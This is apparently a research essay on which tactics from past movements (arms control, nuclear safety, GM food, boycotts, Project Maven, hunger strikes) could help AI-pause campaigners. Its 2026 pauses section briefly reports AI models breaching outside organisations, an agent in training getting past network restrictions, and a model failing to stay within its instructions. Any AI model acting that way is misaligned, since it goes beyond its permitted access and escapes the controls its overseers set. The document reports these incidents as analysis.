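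*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives an American epistemic community a key role in this change. An obvious alternative explanation is that the Soviet system worked badly and the Kremlin feared that an American one would work better. A government that already wants to leave an expensive competition will readily accept a theory that supports leaving, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists added. Adler also reports that the arms control community consisted of several factions that disagreed with one another but had common rivals, which suggests that experts can be useful without agreeing on everything.

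AI has a small equivalent of Pugwash. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This red line is more precise than most slogans, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed government policy in China or the West.

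Private channels can also stop working when relations worsen. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia ran several joint programmes on nuclear security that grew partly out of contacts between scientists. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of those contacts, notes that many of the programmes eventually faltered.

### Scientists and residents against missile sites

American opponents of missile defence got help from suburban residents who had never thought about the theory of arms races. In 1967 the government announced Sentinel, a system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming missiles. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin explained in *Scientific American* that an attacker could fool such a system with cheap decoys. Few voters took notice until the army started choosing sites in the suburbs of large cities.

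Physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, then began telling their neighbours about the warheads. In January 1969 about a thousand people came to a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, near another of the planned sites. The scientists mostly opposed Sentinel because they thought it would fail and provoke the Soviet Union. The residents didn't want hydrogen bombs next door, and some feared an accidental explosion, which was a much smaller danger than the one that worried the arms controllers.

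This was the bridging argument in practice, and it worked quickly. In March 1969 Richard Nixon dropped the city sites and replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mainly defend missile silos in thinly populated states. That met most of the residents' complaints and few of the scientists'. But by then senators had started listening to the technical case, and Safeguard survived in the Senate that August by one vote. The army completed only one site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months of it becoming fully operational.

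People who hope to turn opposition to data centres into opposition to dangerous AI could cite this as an encouraging precedent. An important difference is that Congress had to vote money for missile defence every year, so opponents who lost in 1969 could try again in 1970. Companies don't need Congress to fund their data centres, and they can move them to more welcoming counties.

### The Union of Concerned Scientists

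Staff and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969, at first mainly to oppose the military use of research. Two years later it took up the narrow question of whether the emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors would work. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, these systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, said they would work. But in small-scale tests in Idaho in late 1970, most of the emergency water escaped without reaching the simulated core.

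The physicist Henry Kendall, the economist Daniel Ford and their colleagues publicised the results and argued that the commission lacked the evidence for its assurances. The commission held hearings from January 1972 into 1973, which filled over 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the commission's staff gave documents to the Union's representatives, who could cross-examine witnesses. Several government engineers testified that they had doubts too.

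The commission tightened its rules in December 1973, for example by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate agency, partly because disputes like this one had damaged the commission's reputation. The critics were right that the commission hadn't proved its case, but larger tests later in the decade suggested that they had been too pessimistic about how well the cooling systems worked.

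A handful of people did this without a mass following, but they depended on a public hearing, insiders who would talk, and an official claim that somebody could test. AI critics rarely get a public hearing. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. That creates an opening for technical criticism, but an evaluator who needs a company's permission is in a weaker position than Kendall and Ford, who could question witnesses without the industry's consent.

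### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists avoid campaigning because they expect people to trust them less if they do. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with 1,235 Americans, each of whom read one of six Facebook posts by an invented climate scientist. He reported a finding or described the risks in some posts, and in others called for action in general, for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants, or for more nuclear power stations. People found him less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations, but about equally credible in all the other cases.

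This is fairly reassuring, but only about 200 people read each post, so the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. It also doesn't show why nuclear power was different. The audience may have disliked the technology itself, or may have reacted badly to any specific and disputed remedy. If they were reacting to the remedy, a scientist wouldn't lose trust by saying that AI is dangerous, but might by demanding a pause.

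Advocacy seems riskier when it involves party politics. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020, and Floyd Zhang later surveyed 4,260 Americans, telling some of them about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* less and requested its articles about Covid-19 38% less often. The endorsement did little to raise trust among Biden's supporters.

Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in online experiments published in 2016 that people trusted a climate researcher's advice less when they read that he used a lot of energy at home. An AI researcher who warns about more capable models while training one is open to a more serious charge of hypocrisy.

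All these experiments measured reactions to a single message, usually about the climate. They can't show what happens when hundreds of experts campaign for years, or when opponents spend money attacking the experts.

### Open letters on AI

AI researchers have mostly used the third method, public alarm, and mostly through open letters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and over 30,000 people signed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

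The sentence made concern about the danger respectable but named no policy, so signatories could continue their work without contradicting it. Later letters were more specific. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and politicians from the left and right.

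"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a letter from people inside the AI companies. Earlier letters by technology workers had usually made demands of their employers, as in the protest at Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. "Pacing the Frontier" instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It described each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

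akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 a few days later. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count by company from the first evening, which used LinkedIn to estimate the number of staff:

| | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
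| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees didn't sign, although many of them don't work on research. The signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Pause groups should be careful about how they cite this letter. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories weren't asking any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told her they didn't want a pause. The signatories' own comments, collected by thezvi, vary widely. One OpenAI employee described a deadly race, and another thought an indefinite ban might become necessary. A third was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to many artificial superintelligences. Like Adler's arms controllers,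 the signatories agreed on less than their opponents supposed.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it could provide. But a letter that followed his advice would probably have lost most of the senior signatories, whose names were the main reason the actual letter made news.

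The employees' letter had asked the government to make coordination possible. It got an indirect reply in September, when the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies themselves to work together until they had made enough progress on safety (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### The intelligence explosion paper

On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Microsoft, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic speeding up of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research.

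Part of the argument depends on a number called *r*, the return on research effort. It is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research put into it doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the research makes the software 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8, times better. When AI software does the research, this more than doubles the research workforce, so the next round goes faster. If *r* is 0.7, the software becomes only about 1.6 times better, and each round goes more slowly than the last.

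董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that the paper cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. With full automation and similar returns, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates may exaggerate what extra researchers could achieve with existing chips, because companies were also buying far more chips during the period studied.

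The paper doesn't present any of this as certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists several obstacles that the paper says could prevent it, including shortages of computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns. The paper calls for mandatory reporting, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. It goes further than the July letter, and some of the same people signed both.

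### How AI differs from the nuclear case

Like AI researchers today, the atomic scientists warned about a technology they had built. But the physicists of 1945 had worked for a government, had no financial stake in the bomb, and were mostly returning to universities. Many signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" still build the models and own part of the company that sells them. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that company staff signed the September paper in a personal capacity, which doesn't remove their financial interest.

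AI experts also disagree about whether the danger exists. In 1946 scientists argued about what to do with the bomb, but nobody doubted that it could destroy a city. The Future of Life Institute cites a large 2023 survey in which 53% of machine learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least as likely as not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025 and described a similar division between observers who expected AI research to become fully automated and others who saw AI as one more software tool. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of extinction and took no part in the September paper.

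A politician who doesn't want to act can therefore find an eminent scientist who agrees with her. Haas's theory suggests that such disagreement will weaken the experts' influence, since an epistemic community needs shared beliefs about causes and shared standards of evidence. AI safety researchers share some beliefs about causes but few standards of evidence, since they disagree about how to test for loss of control.

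### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think the companies benefit from these warnings. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source AI. Strict rules cost a small rival more, relative to its size, than they cost OpenAI. A warning also advertises the product, because a model powerful enough to threaten civilisation is presumably also useful to businesses.

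A coordinated slowdown could also suit the leading companies, which would keep their lead and their customers while spending less on training. Agreements between competitors to produce less are usually illegal for that reason. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", in statements that thezvi quotes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, whom it calls a leading proponent of AI acceleration, said after the break-in at Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

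The Future of Life Institute concedes that companies have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of AI, but replies that Hinton and Bengio give the same warnings from outside those companies. This is a good reply because neither is selling a model. Hinton left Google in 2023, and Bengio has spent his career at a university. Independent scientists have reputations and research grants to protect, but they could protect those without predicting a catastrophe. Warning of catastrophe would also be odd marketing by the standards of other industries, since tobacco and asbestos companies spent decades denying that their products killed people.

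The critics' argument is stronger when they look at what the companies leave out. The July letter committed nobody to any action, and signatories gave up almost nothing by requesting tools that someone might use later. So it is weak evidence that they would accept a pause that hurt their own company. But a company can profit from a true warning, so showing that it profits doesn't show that the danger is small.

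Pause groups can avoid part of this problem by choosing whose warnings they cite. Warnings from company heads did not convince the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, while PauseAI's sign-ups peaked in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. A resignation is harder to dismiss as advertising, but a researcher can resign only once and afterwards no longer sees what the company is building.

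## Pressure on companies instead of governments

Jacob Coxon's resignation embarrassed Anthropic and deprived it of a researcher. Campaigners and staff can harm a company in both ways without going through a government. The LSE USAPP blog (2018) calls this "private politics", as opposed to the "public politics" of lobbying legislators and regulators. Private politics suits pause groups because they have very few allies in office.

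### What makes a company yield

In a 2006 study of how businesses in the American South responded to the civil rights movement, the political scientist Joseph Luders found that they tended to give in when a protest cost them more than giving in would. In 1960, sit-ins at the segregated lunch counter of Woolworth's in Greensboro, North Carolina, drove away regular customers, and a manager put the loss at about $200,000. Serving Black customers there cost the store much less, and it began doing so that July.

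Campaigners can make a company's position more expensive in at least five ways:

- Lost sales: in 1995 Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point, and Shell dropped the plan, although the British government had approved it.
- Damaged reputation: people who think badly of a company may not want to work for it or invest in it, even if they still buy its products.
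- Dearer capital: if investors will pay less for its shares, a company has to sell more of them to raise the same amount.
- Staff unrest: employees can refuse work, leak documents or leave.
- Pressure through a buyer or supplier: when Fruit of the Loom closed a unionised factory in Honduras, American students persuaded universities to stop licensing clothes from its subsidiary Russell. Soule (2021), in *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, puts the lost sales at $50 million. The company agreed in November 2009 to open a new factory and rehire the workers.

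King (2011) distinguishes "market disruption", which takes resources away from a company, from "mediated disruption", which damages its image through the press. A group of 200 people can't take much away from a large company, but it can damage the company's image if journalists are interested.

A company can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King studied 221 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies often publicised their good deeds, which dilutes the criticism without acknowledging the boycott. An AI company could similarly respond to a march about extinction risk by publicising its work on cancer research.

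### Protests and share prices

In 2007 Brayden King and Sarah Soule published a study of 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all of them reported in the New York Times. For each company, they used the 239 days before the period they were studying to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market:

$$\text{expected return} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{market return}$$

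Suppose α is 0 and β is 1.2. If the market rises by 1% in a day, the shares should rise by 1.2%. If they rise by only 0.9%, the "abnormal return" that day is −0.3 percentage points. King and Soule added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before each protest to five days after it. They started early because news of a planned protest often gets out in advance.

On average, the shares did 1.03% worse than expected over the 26 days, but other events can affect a company's share price in that time. When King and Soule removed 68 protests that coincided with events such as lawsuits or earnings announcements, the shortfall was 0.40%. They call this slightly smaller, though it is less than half the original figure. Their two-day result is more convincing because other news had less time to affect the price. That shortfall was about 0.3% with or without the 68 protests.

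Neither the size of the crowd nor a boycott made a significant difference, but press coverage did. Each extra paragraph in the New York Times was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 points. Protests about workers' or consumers' complaints also did more damage than others. Companies that had received a lot of coverage in the previous year suffered less, perhaps because investors felt they knew enough about them.

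This is discouraging for groups campaigning about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the news every day, and most marches outside their offices are about neither working conditions nor what customers get for their money. King and Soule also measured share prices rather than concessions, and a company can easily tolerate a 0.3% fall in its share price.

### Which boycotts win

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied whether companies conceded to boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. According to a summary in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 companies (37%) conceded, and an earlier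 fall in sales made no significant difference to whether they did.

King's explanation is that managers worry more about their company's reputation than its revenue. He says in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little impact on sales. The Brent Spar boycott's effect on sales was therefore unusual.

The Kellogg School of Management, where King teaches, describes an analysis of 133 boycotts against 177 companies in which about a quarter won a concession. That figure is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample included only those that reached a national newspaper. Journalists may also write more about a boycott when the company looks ready to give in, so some of the attention may be a result of success.

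### GM ingredients in British supermarkets

The frozen food chain Iceland announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, but its larger rivals waited. Sales of GM tomato purée fell sharply after August 1998, when the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. In the spring of 1999 Sainsbury's formed a group with Marks & Spencer and two foreign retailers to find non-GM supplies, and Tesco announced that it would clear GM products from its shelves.

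Campaigners had not convinced Tesco that GM food was dangerous. According to a press article reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute, the company still believed assurances that the food was perfectly safe. Tesco nevertheless set up a task force with Greenpeace. It had nothing to gain from defending another company's seeds to its own customers.

A made-up example shows how little the supermarkets had to gain from GM soya. Suppose a shop sells £100 of biscuits and makes £25 profit on them. The soya ingredients cost £2, and GM soya is 5% cheaper, which saves 10p. If one customer in 50 buys biscuits elsewhere because of the GM soya, the shop loses 50p of profit. It loses far more if that customer does the rest of her shopping elsewhere too.

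Schurman argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the European campaign's success. Schurman and Munro's *Targeting capital* attributes the American movement's failure to differences in the chain of companies between the seed producer and the shopper. A few British supermarkets sold most of the country's groceries, many of them under their own names, so complaints about an ingredient were directed at Tesco or Sainsbury's, and either could tell hundreds of suppliers to change it. Campaigners didn't need the agreement of Monsanto, which had a great deal to lose.

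The food scientist Nettleton (1999) doubted that the supermarkets were following their customers. She complained that Sainsbury's had abandoned GM food after proving that people would buy it labelled, and concluded that campaigners had never really wanted labels. But by then the supermarkets were acting together, and a parliamentary committee quoted in The Nation's *The Politics of Food* expected Britain would soon have no market for GM food.

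The supermarkets mostly kept their promise on ingredients, and GM food is still rare on British shelves. A later promise about animal feed did not last. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op stopped requiring farmers to raise own-brand poultry on non-GM feed, which they said had become too hard to find. The law doesn't require a label on meat from animals that ate GM feed, so shoppers couldn't tell from the packaging that anything had changed.

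### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. After Google's role became public in March 2018, over 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

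This was a victory, and the campaign explains its timing better than any rival explanation does. But conceding cost Google little. The contract was initially worth about $9 million. Leaked emails showed that managers hoped related work would grow to $250 million a year, only about 0.2% of Google's revenue. Skilled engineers were hard to replace, so losing a few dozen of them could have cost Google more than the contract was worth.

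Maven continued with other contractors. In 2021 Google signed Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and staff organised against that too. This time Google kept the contract, and in 2024 fired about 50 people after sit-ins at its offices. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles.

The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, including Maven, often ended in partial or reversible successes. The outcome depended partly on what it would cost the organisation to change and whether it had an alternative. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat getting a promise kept as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Google's staff won in 2018, when technology companies were competing for engineers, and lost in 2024, after a wave of layoffs. This may be a coincidence, but it is what Luders's comparison of costs would predict.

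### How exposed are AI companies?

Harrison's argument that AI companies weren't seeking near-term profit is much weaker now that they have large revenues and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. In 2023 he gave two other reasons to doubt that pressure on these companies could stop them developing AI. He argued that people used AI in too many ways to boycott it, and that many of the models were free.

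The companies also depend on investors. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If bad publicity lowered that valuation by 1%, OpenAI's existing owners would have to give up roughly $300 million more in shares to raise the same sum.

But the growth in revenue has also made a pause more expensive. In 2022 OpenAI could have stopped training larger models without losing many paying customers, because it had few. In 2026 it would risk losing customers to a rival with a better model. So Harrison's conclusion may be right even though one of his reasons is out of date.

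His point about the many uses of AI still holds for ordinary consumers, who often don't know which company's model a product uses, but large business customers do know. A bank or hospital group could play the part Tesco played for GM food, for instance by buying only from AI companies that accept outside audits. It would be less likely to demand a pause, since it benefits from better models, whereas Tesco's customers didn't benefit from GM soya.

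Free users matter a little more than they did, because OpenAI began showing them advertisements in 2026.

AI companies probably depend most on their researchers. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which suggests that such staff are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, over 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Objections from staff also helped stop Greg Brockman's political gift in 2026.

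AI researchers could probably stop a training run if enough of them refused to work on it. But in 2023, OpenAI's staff used this power to restore a chief executive who wanted to move fast. Many researchers own shares that would lose value in a pause. Google's engineers could oppose Project Maven without giving up anything they cared about, while many AI researchers would be asking their employer to stop the work they had joined to do.

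### Hunger strikes and a boycott

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Hunger strikers usually address governments, as several climate activists have done. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't put pressure on a company, but that "coming every day" and "actually being annoying" do.

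Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies did too. The demand was modest, because Google DeepMind would not have to stop alone. The company responded with a general statement that safety was a priority. Trazzi gave up after a week and Reichstadter after about a month, without a commitment from either company. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race took the same demand to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI.

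Hassabis did come close to saying it in January 2026, when an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he replied, "I think so." The hunger strike may have made journalists more likely to ask. But he had long favoured international cooperation on AI, so he might have given the same answer a year earlier. His remark also doesn't bind his company.

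Prisoners' hunger strikes put pressure on governments partly because a government is responsible for the people it imprisons, whereas a technology company has no such duty to a hunger striker outside its offices. The company may still worry about bad publicity if the striker dies, but campaigners are unlikely to want to rely on that risk.

The largest consumer boycott of an AI company, QuitGPT, was about political donations and military work rather than technical or speculative risks. The campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions began early in 2026, partly because of Brockman's donations to a group supporting Donald Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just after the government had cut off Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The research firm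 Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day.

Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance but kept the contract. Many of its own staff had also objected, so we can't tell how much the customers influenced the change. As in the boycotts King studied, the company gave way after heavy coverage of a threat to its reputation, and it gave up little.

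The boycott also shows why this tactic is awkward for pause groups. Many people who left ChatGPT switched to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Switching made sense for people angry about surveillance, but it didn't address fears about loss of control, because it moved money from one company training more capable models to another.

### The training pauses of 2026

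By the autumn of 2026, two leading companies had stopped some of their own work:

| Made public | Company | What it paused or held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks; its largest planned run of that kind waited until 28 August | Tighter security after the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests, and some higher-risk training for several weeks | Security problems, after its models had breached outside organisations |
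| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past network restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its instructions in tests |

Stop the AI Race protested in San Francisco on 17 September, and eight days later OpenAI had paused much of its most advanced work. The timing is weak evidence that the protest contributed, because only about two dozen people came and the incident that OpenAI blamed for the pause happened afterwards, on 20 September. The companies' own explanation is also plausible, since a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them even without protests.

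That doesn't rule out pressure as a further cause. The best evidence of it would be internal records. Senator Hawley's inquiry into the break-in might obtain emails or minutes in which managers discussed publicity, customers or staff when they decided to pause. In the case of Maven, the executive in charge told her staff about the backlash herself.

It would also help to know when each company learned of its problems. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but it disclosed them only after Hugging Face disclosed its own. If Anthropic had known for months and kept training, publicity would explain its pause better than security, but if it discovered the breaches only in July, security would be enough to explain the pause.

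How a pause ends also helps show why the company paused. A company worried about security should resume once engineers have fixed the fault, regardless of press coverage, while one worried about its reputation might resume when coverage fades or stay paused after the repair is finished.

Researchers could also compare companies. Marchers visited the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind had announced no similar pause by early October. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the marches, though three companies are too few to settle the question.

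Even good evidence of pressure might not show that protest mattered, because journalists, investors, senators and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were all putting pressure on the companies that summer. King's research suggests a more modest role for protesters, since companies are more likely to concede to a well-publicised campaign when their reputation has just suffered. The months after the break-in were therefore a good time to make demands, even if the demands did not cause the pauses.

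None of the pauses met those demands. The companies stopped temporarily, on their own terms, to make their systems secure enough to continue.

### Why competition limits concessions

Competition helped the campaign against GM food. Once the supermarket chain Iceland had dropped GM ingredients, every chain that kept them risked losing customers to one that didn't, and the last to change would have looked the worst. In AI, a company that stops training risks losing users, because it keeps its existing model while its rivals release better ones. The QuitGPT boycott showed how fast users can switch.

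Anthropic's safety policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic presents itself as the most cautious of the leading companies, so campaigners are unlikely to get an unconditional pause from the others.

Competition is less of an obstacle to cheap measures. Anthropic was the first to offer independent evaluators a place inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators cost little and don't prevent a company from releasing its next model, so Anthropic could go first without much risk. OpenAI would have looked careless if it had refused.

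Trazzi's conditional demand similarly tries to reduce what a company would lose by pausing. A company that promises to stop if the others do doesn't risk being left behind, and it can no longer use the excuse that a rival would carry on. But the promise doesn't require a company to do anything as long as one important competitor refuses, and the competitors include Chinese companies that San Francisco marchers can't easily reach. Several chief executives could therefore make the promise sincerely and never have to stop.

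Such a promise would have no effect unless it named the companies that must join and the kind of training that would stop. Someone would also need to check compliance, because each company would gain from secretly continuing while the others stopped. Supermarkets' promises were easier to check, because a laboratory could buy a packet of biscuits and test it for GM soya.

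## Which tactics carry over to pause and AI-safety groups

Pause groups can get at most a few hundred people to protest, and most have little money, so they have to choose between tactics. A tactic from another movement is worth copying if the conditions that made it work also hold for AI. If AI campaigners have already tried the tactic, their results are better evidence than the analogy.

In this table, "safety laws" are rules such as compulsory testing and incident reporting.

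| Tactic | Why it worked elsewhere | Present for AI? | Results so far | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small protests timed to the news | Journalists wanted pictures and critics for a story they were already covering | Yes | Publicity, few marchers | Worth copying for publicity, weak at winning concessions | Medium |
| Disruption | It drew attention or made a project too costly | Attention yes, cost hardly | No concessions | Risky until a pause has more committed supporters | Low |
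| Broad coalitions | Different groups wanted the same decision | Only for some laws | A larger march, one defensive win in Congress | Good for safety laws, doubtful for a pause | Medium |
| Persuading legislators directly | Politicians relied on people who knew the subject | Yes | Bills introduced, none passed | Good for starting a law, not enough to pass one | Medium |
| Building organisations before a triggering event | Existing groups could use sudden attention | Yes | New recruits and a bill ready in time | Useful to every group | Fairly high |

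### What campaigns about AI have won so far

Much of the direct evidence comes from the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues analysed. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", which produced 296 results, and added cases from two academic studies and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable company or authority, and they stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything different from new ones. This is a sensible way to study how disputes unfold, but it can't show how often campaigners win, because a campaign that nobody noticed would not be in the sample.

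The quickest wins came when the harm was immediate, everyone knew which organisation was responsible, and that organisation could easily switch to an alternative. British students got rid of an exam-grading algorithm in the same year that they began to protest. Junior doctors at Stanford got rid of an algorithm that had left them out of the first Covid vaccinations, and within days Stanford went back to letting people decide.

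Only two of the 43 disputes were about advanced AI in general: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic. Neither achieved its demand. Pi and colleagues think the letter faced two obstacles: the harm had not happened yet, and the demand threatened the industry's main business. They advise campaigners in this position to gather evidence and win procedural safeguards first.

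Three cases suggest that a threat to a company's main business is a bigger obstacle to a campaign than the fact that the harm hasn't happened yet. In 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos on customers' devices for images of child abuse. It paused the plan a month later after complaints about privacy, and eventually cancelled it. A New Zealand minister halted a plan to use an algorithm to identify vulnerable children. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, persuaded their town to remove data centres from its permitted land uses before anyone had built one there. All three decisions came before the feared harm had happened. But Apple could keep selling phones without the scanner, whereas an AI company that stops training better models may lose its customers.

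In *AI Is on the March*, a 2025 report for Social Change Lab, Rogers and colleagues found that AI campaign groups were split between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with extinction. According to Transformer, they also thought that most advocacy was too slow and relied too much on insiders. They recommended closer coordination, shared infrastructure, and funding for decentralised public campaigning.

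Civic safety initiatives reportedly received less than 0.1% of global AI funding. But companies spend so much on chips and data centres that almost any charity's budget would be tiny by comparison. Comparing the initiatives' funding with the industry's spending on lobbying would better show whether campaigners are outmatched.

### Small protests timed to the news

Journalists covering a new story often want a picture and a critic to quote. A small protest can supply both, as the stunts against GM crops did. AI companies are in the news nearly every day, so pause groups have many occasions for such protests.

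Holding a protest around the time of major AI news doesn't seem to bring out more marchers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was widely covered in the week of the London march in February 2026, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. The San Francisco protest soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation was one of the smallest of the year.

A more encouraging case is PauseAI's small protest in the summer of 2025 over Google DeepMind's alleged breach of a safety commitment. That August, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter, signed by 60 British parliamentarians, that made the same complaint. The letter might well have happened without the protest, since the group was also contacting politicians directly. The case still suggests that a small protest should make a complaint specific enough for a politician to repeat.

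### Disruption

Disruption can work by drawing attention to an issue or by making a project too expensive to continue. The farmers and students who occupied the reactor site at Wyhl did both. AI protesters can draw attention by blocking the entrance to a company's office, but this doesn't affect a training run in a data centre hundreds of miles away.

Scholars of social movements are more positive about disruption than the public is. Social Change Lab and Apollo Academic Surveys surveyed 120 of them, mostly sociologists and political scientists. They rated "the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics" as the most important for success of the tactical factors listed, and 69% called it very or quite important. In a YouGov poll, 78% of the British public said that disruptive protests hinder a cause.

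The scholars' answers depended on how popular the cause already was:

- For an issue with high awareness and support, such as climate change, 69% thought disruption could be effective.
- For an issue with little of either, 48% thought it would be at least somewhat effective and 42% at least somewhat ineffective. Among 120 people, that is a gap of about seven.

The experts also preferred protests aimed at the institutions causing the harm. Even for climate protests, 45% agreed that disruption backfires, meaning it causes an overall loss such as lower public support. Social Change Lab's explanation is that experts think some disruptive tactics work very well and others only do damage.

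The word "strategic" makes the survey's top answer hard to disagree with, because people tend to call a disruption strategic once it has worked. The sample also wasn't random. Social Change Lab listed about 100 academics whose work it rated highly or who edited leading journals, and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Just over half of the list replied, so more than half of the 120 respondents must have come through recommendations, and people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do. None of the published questions was about AI.

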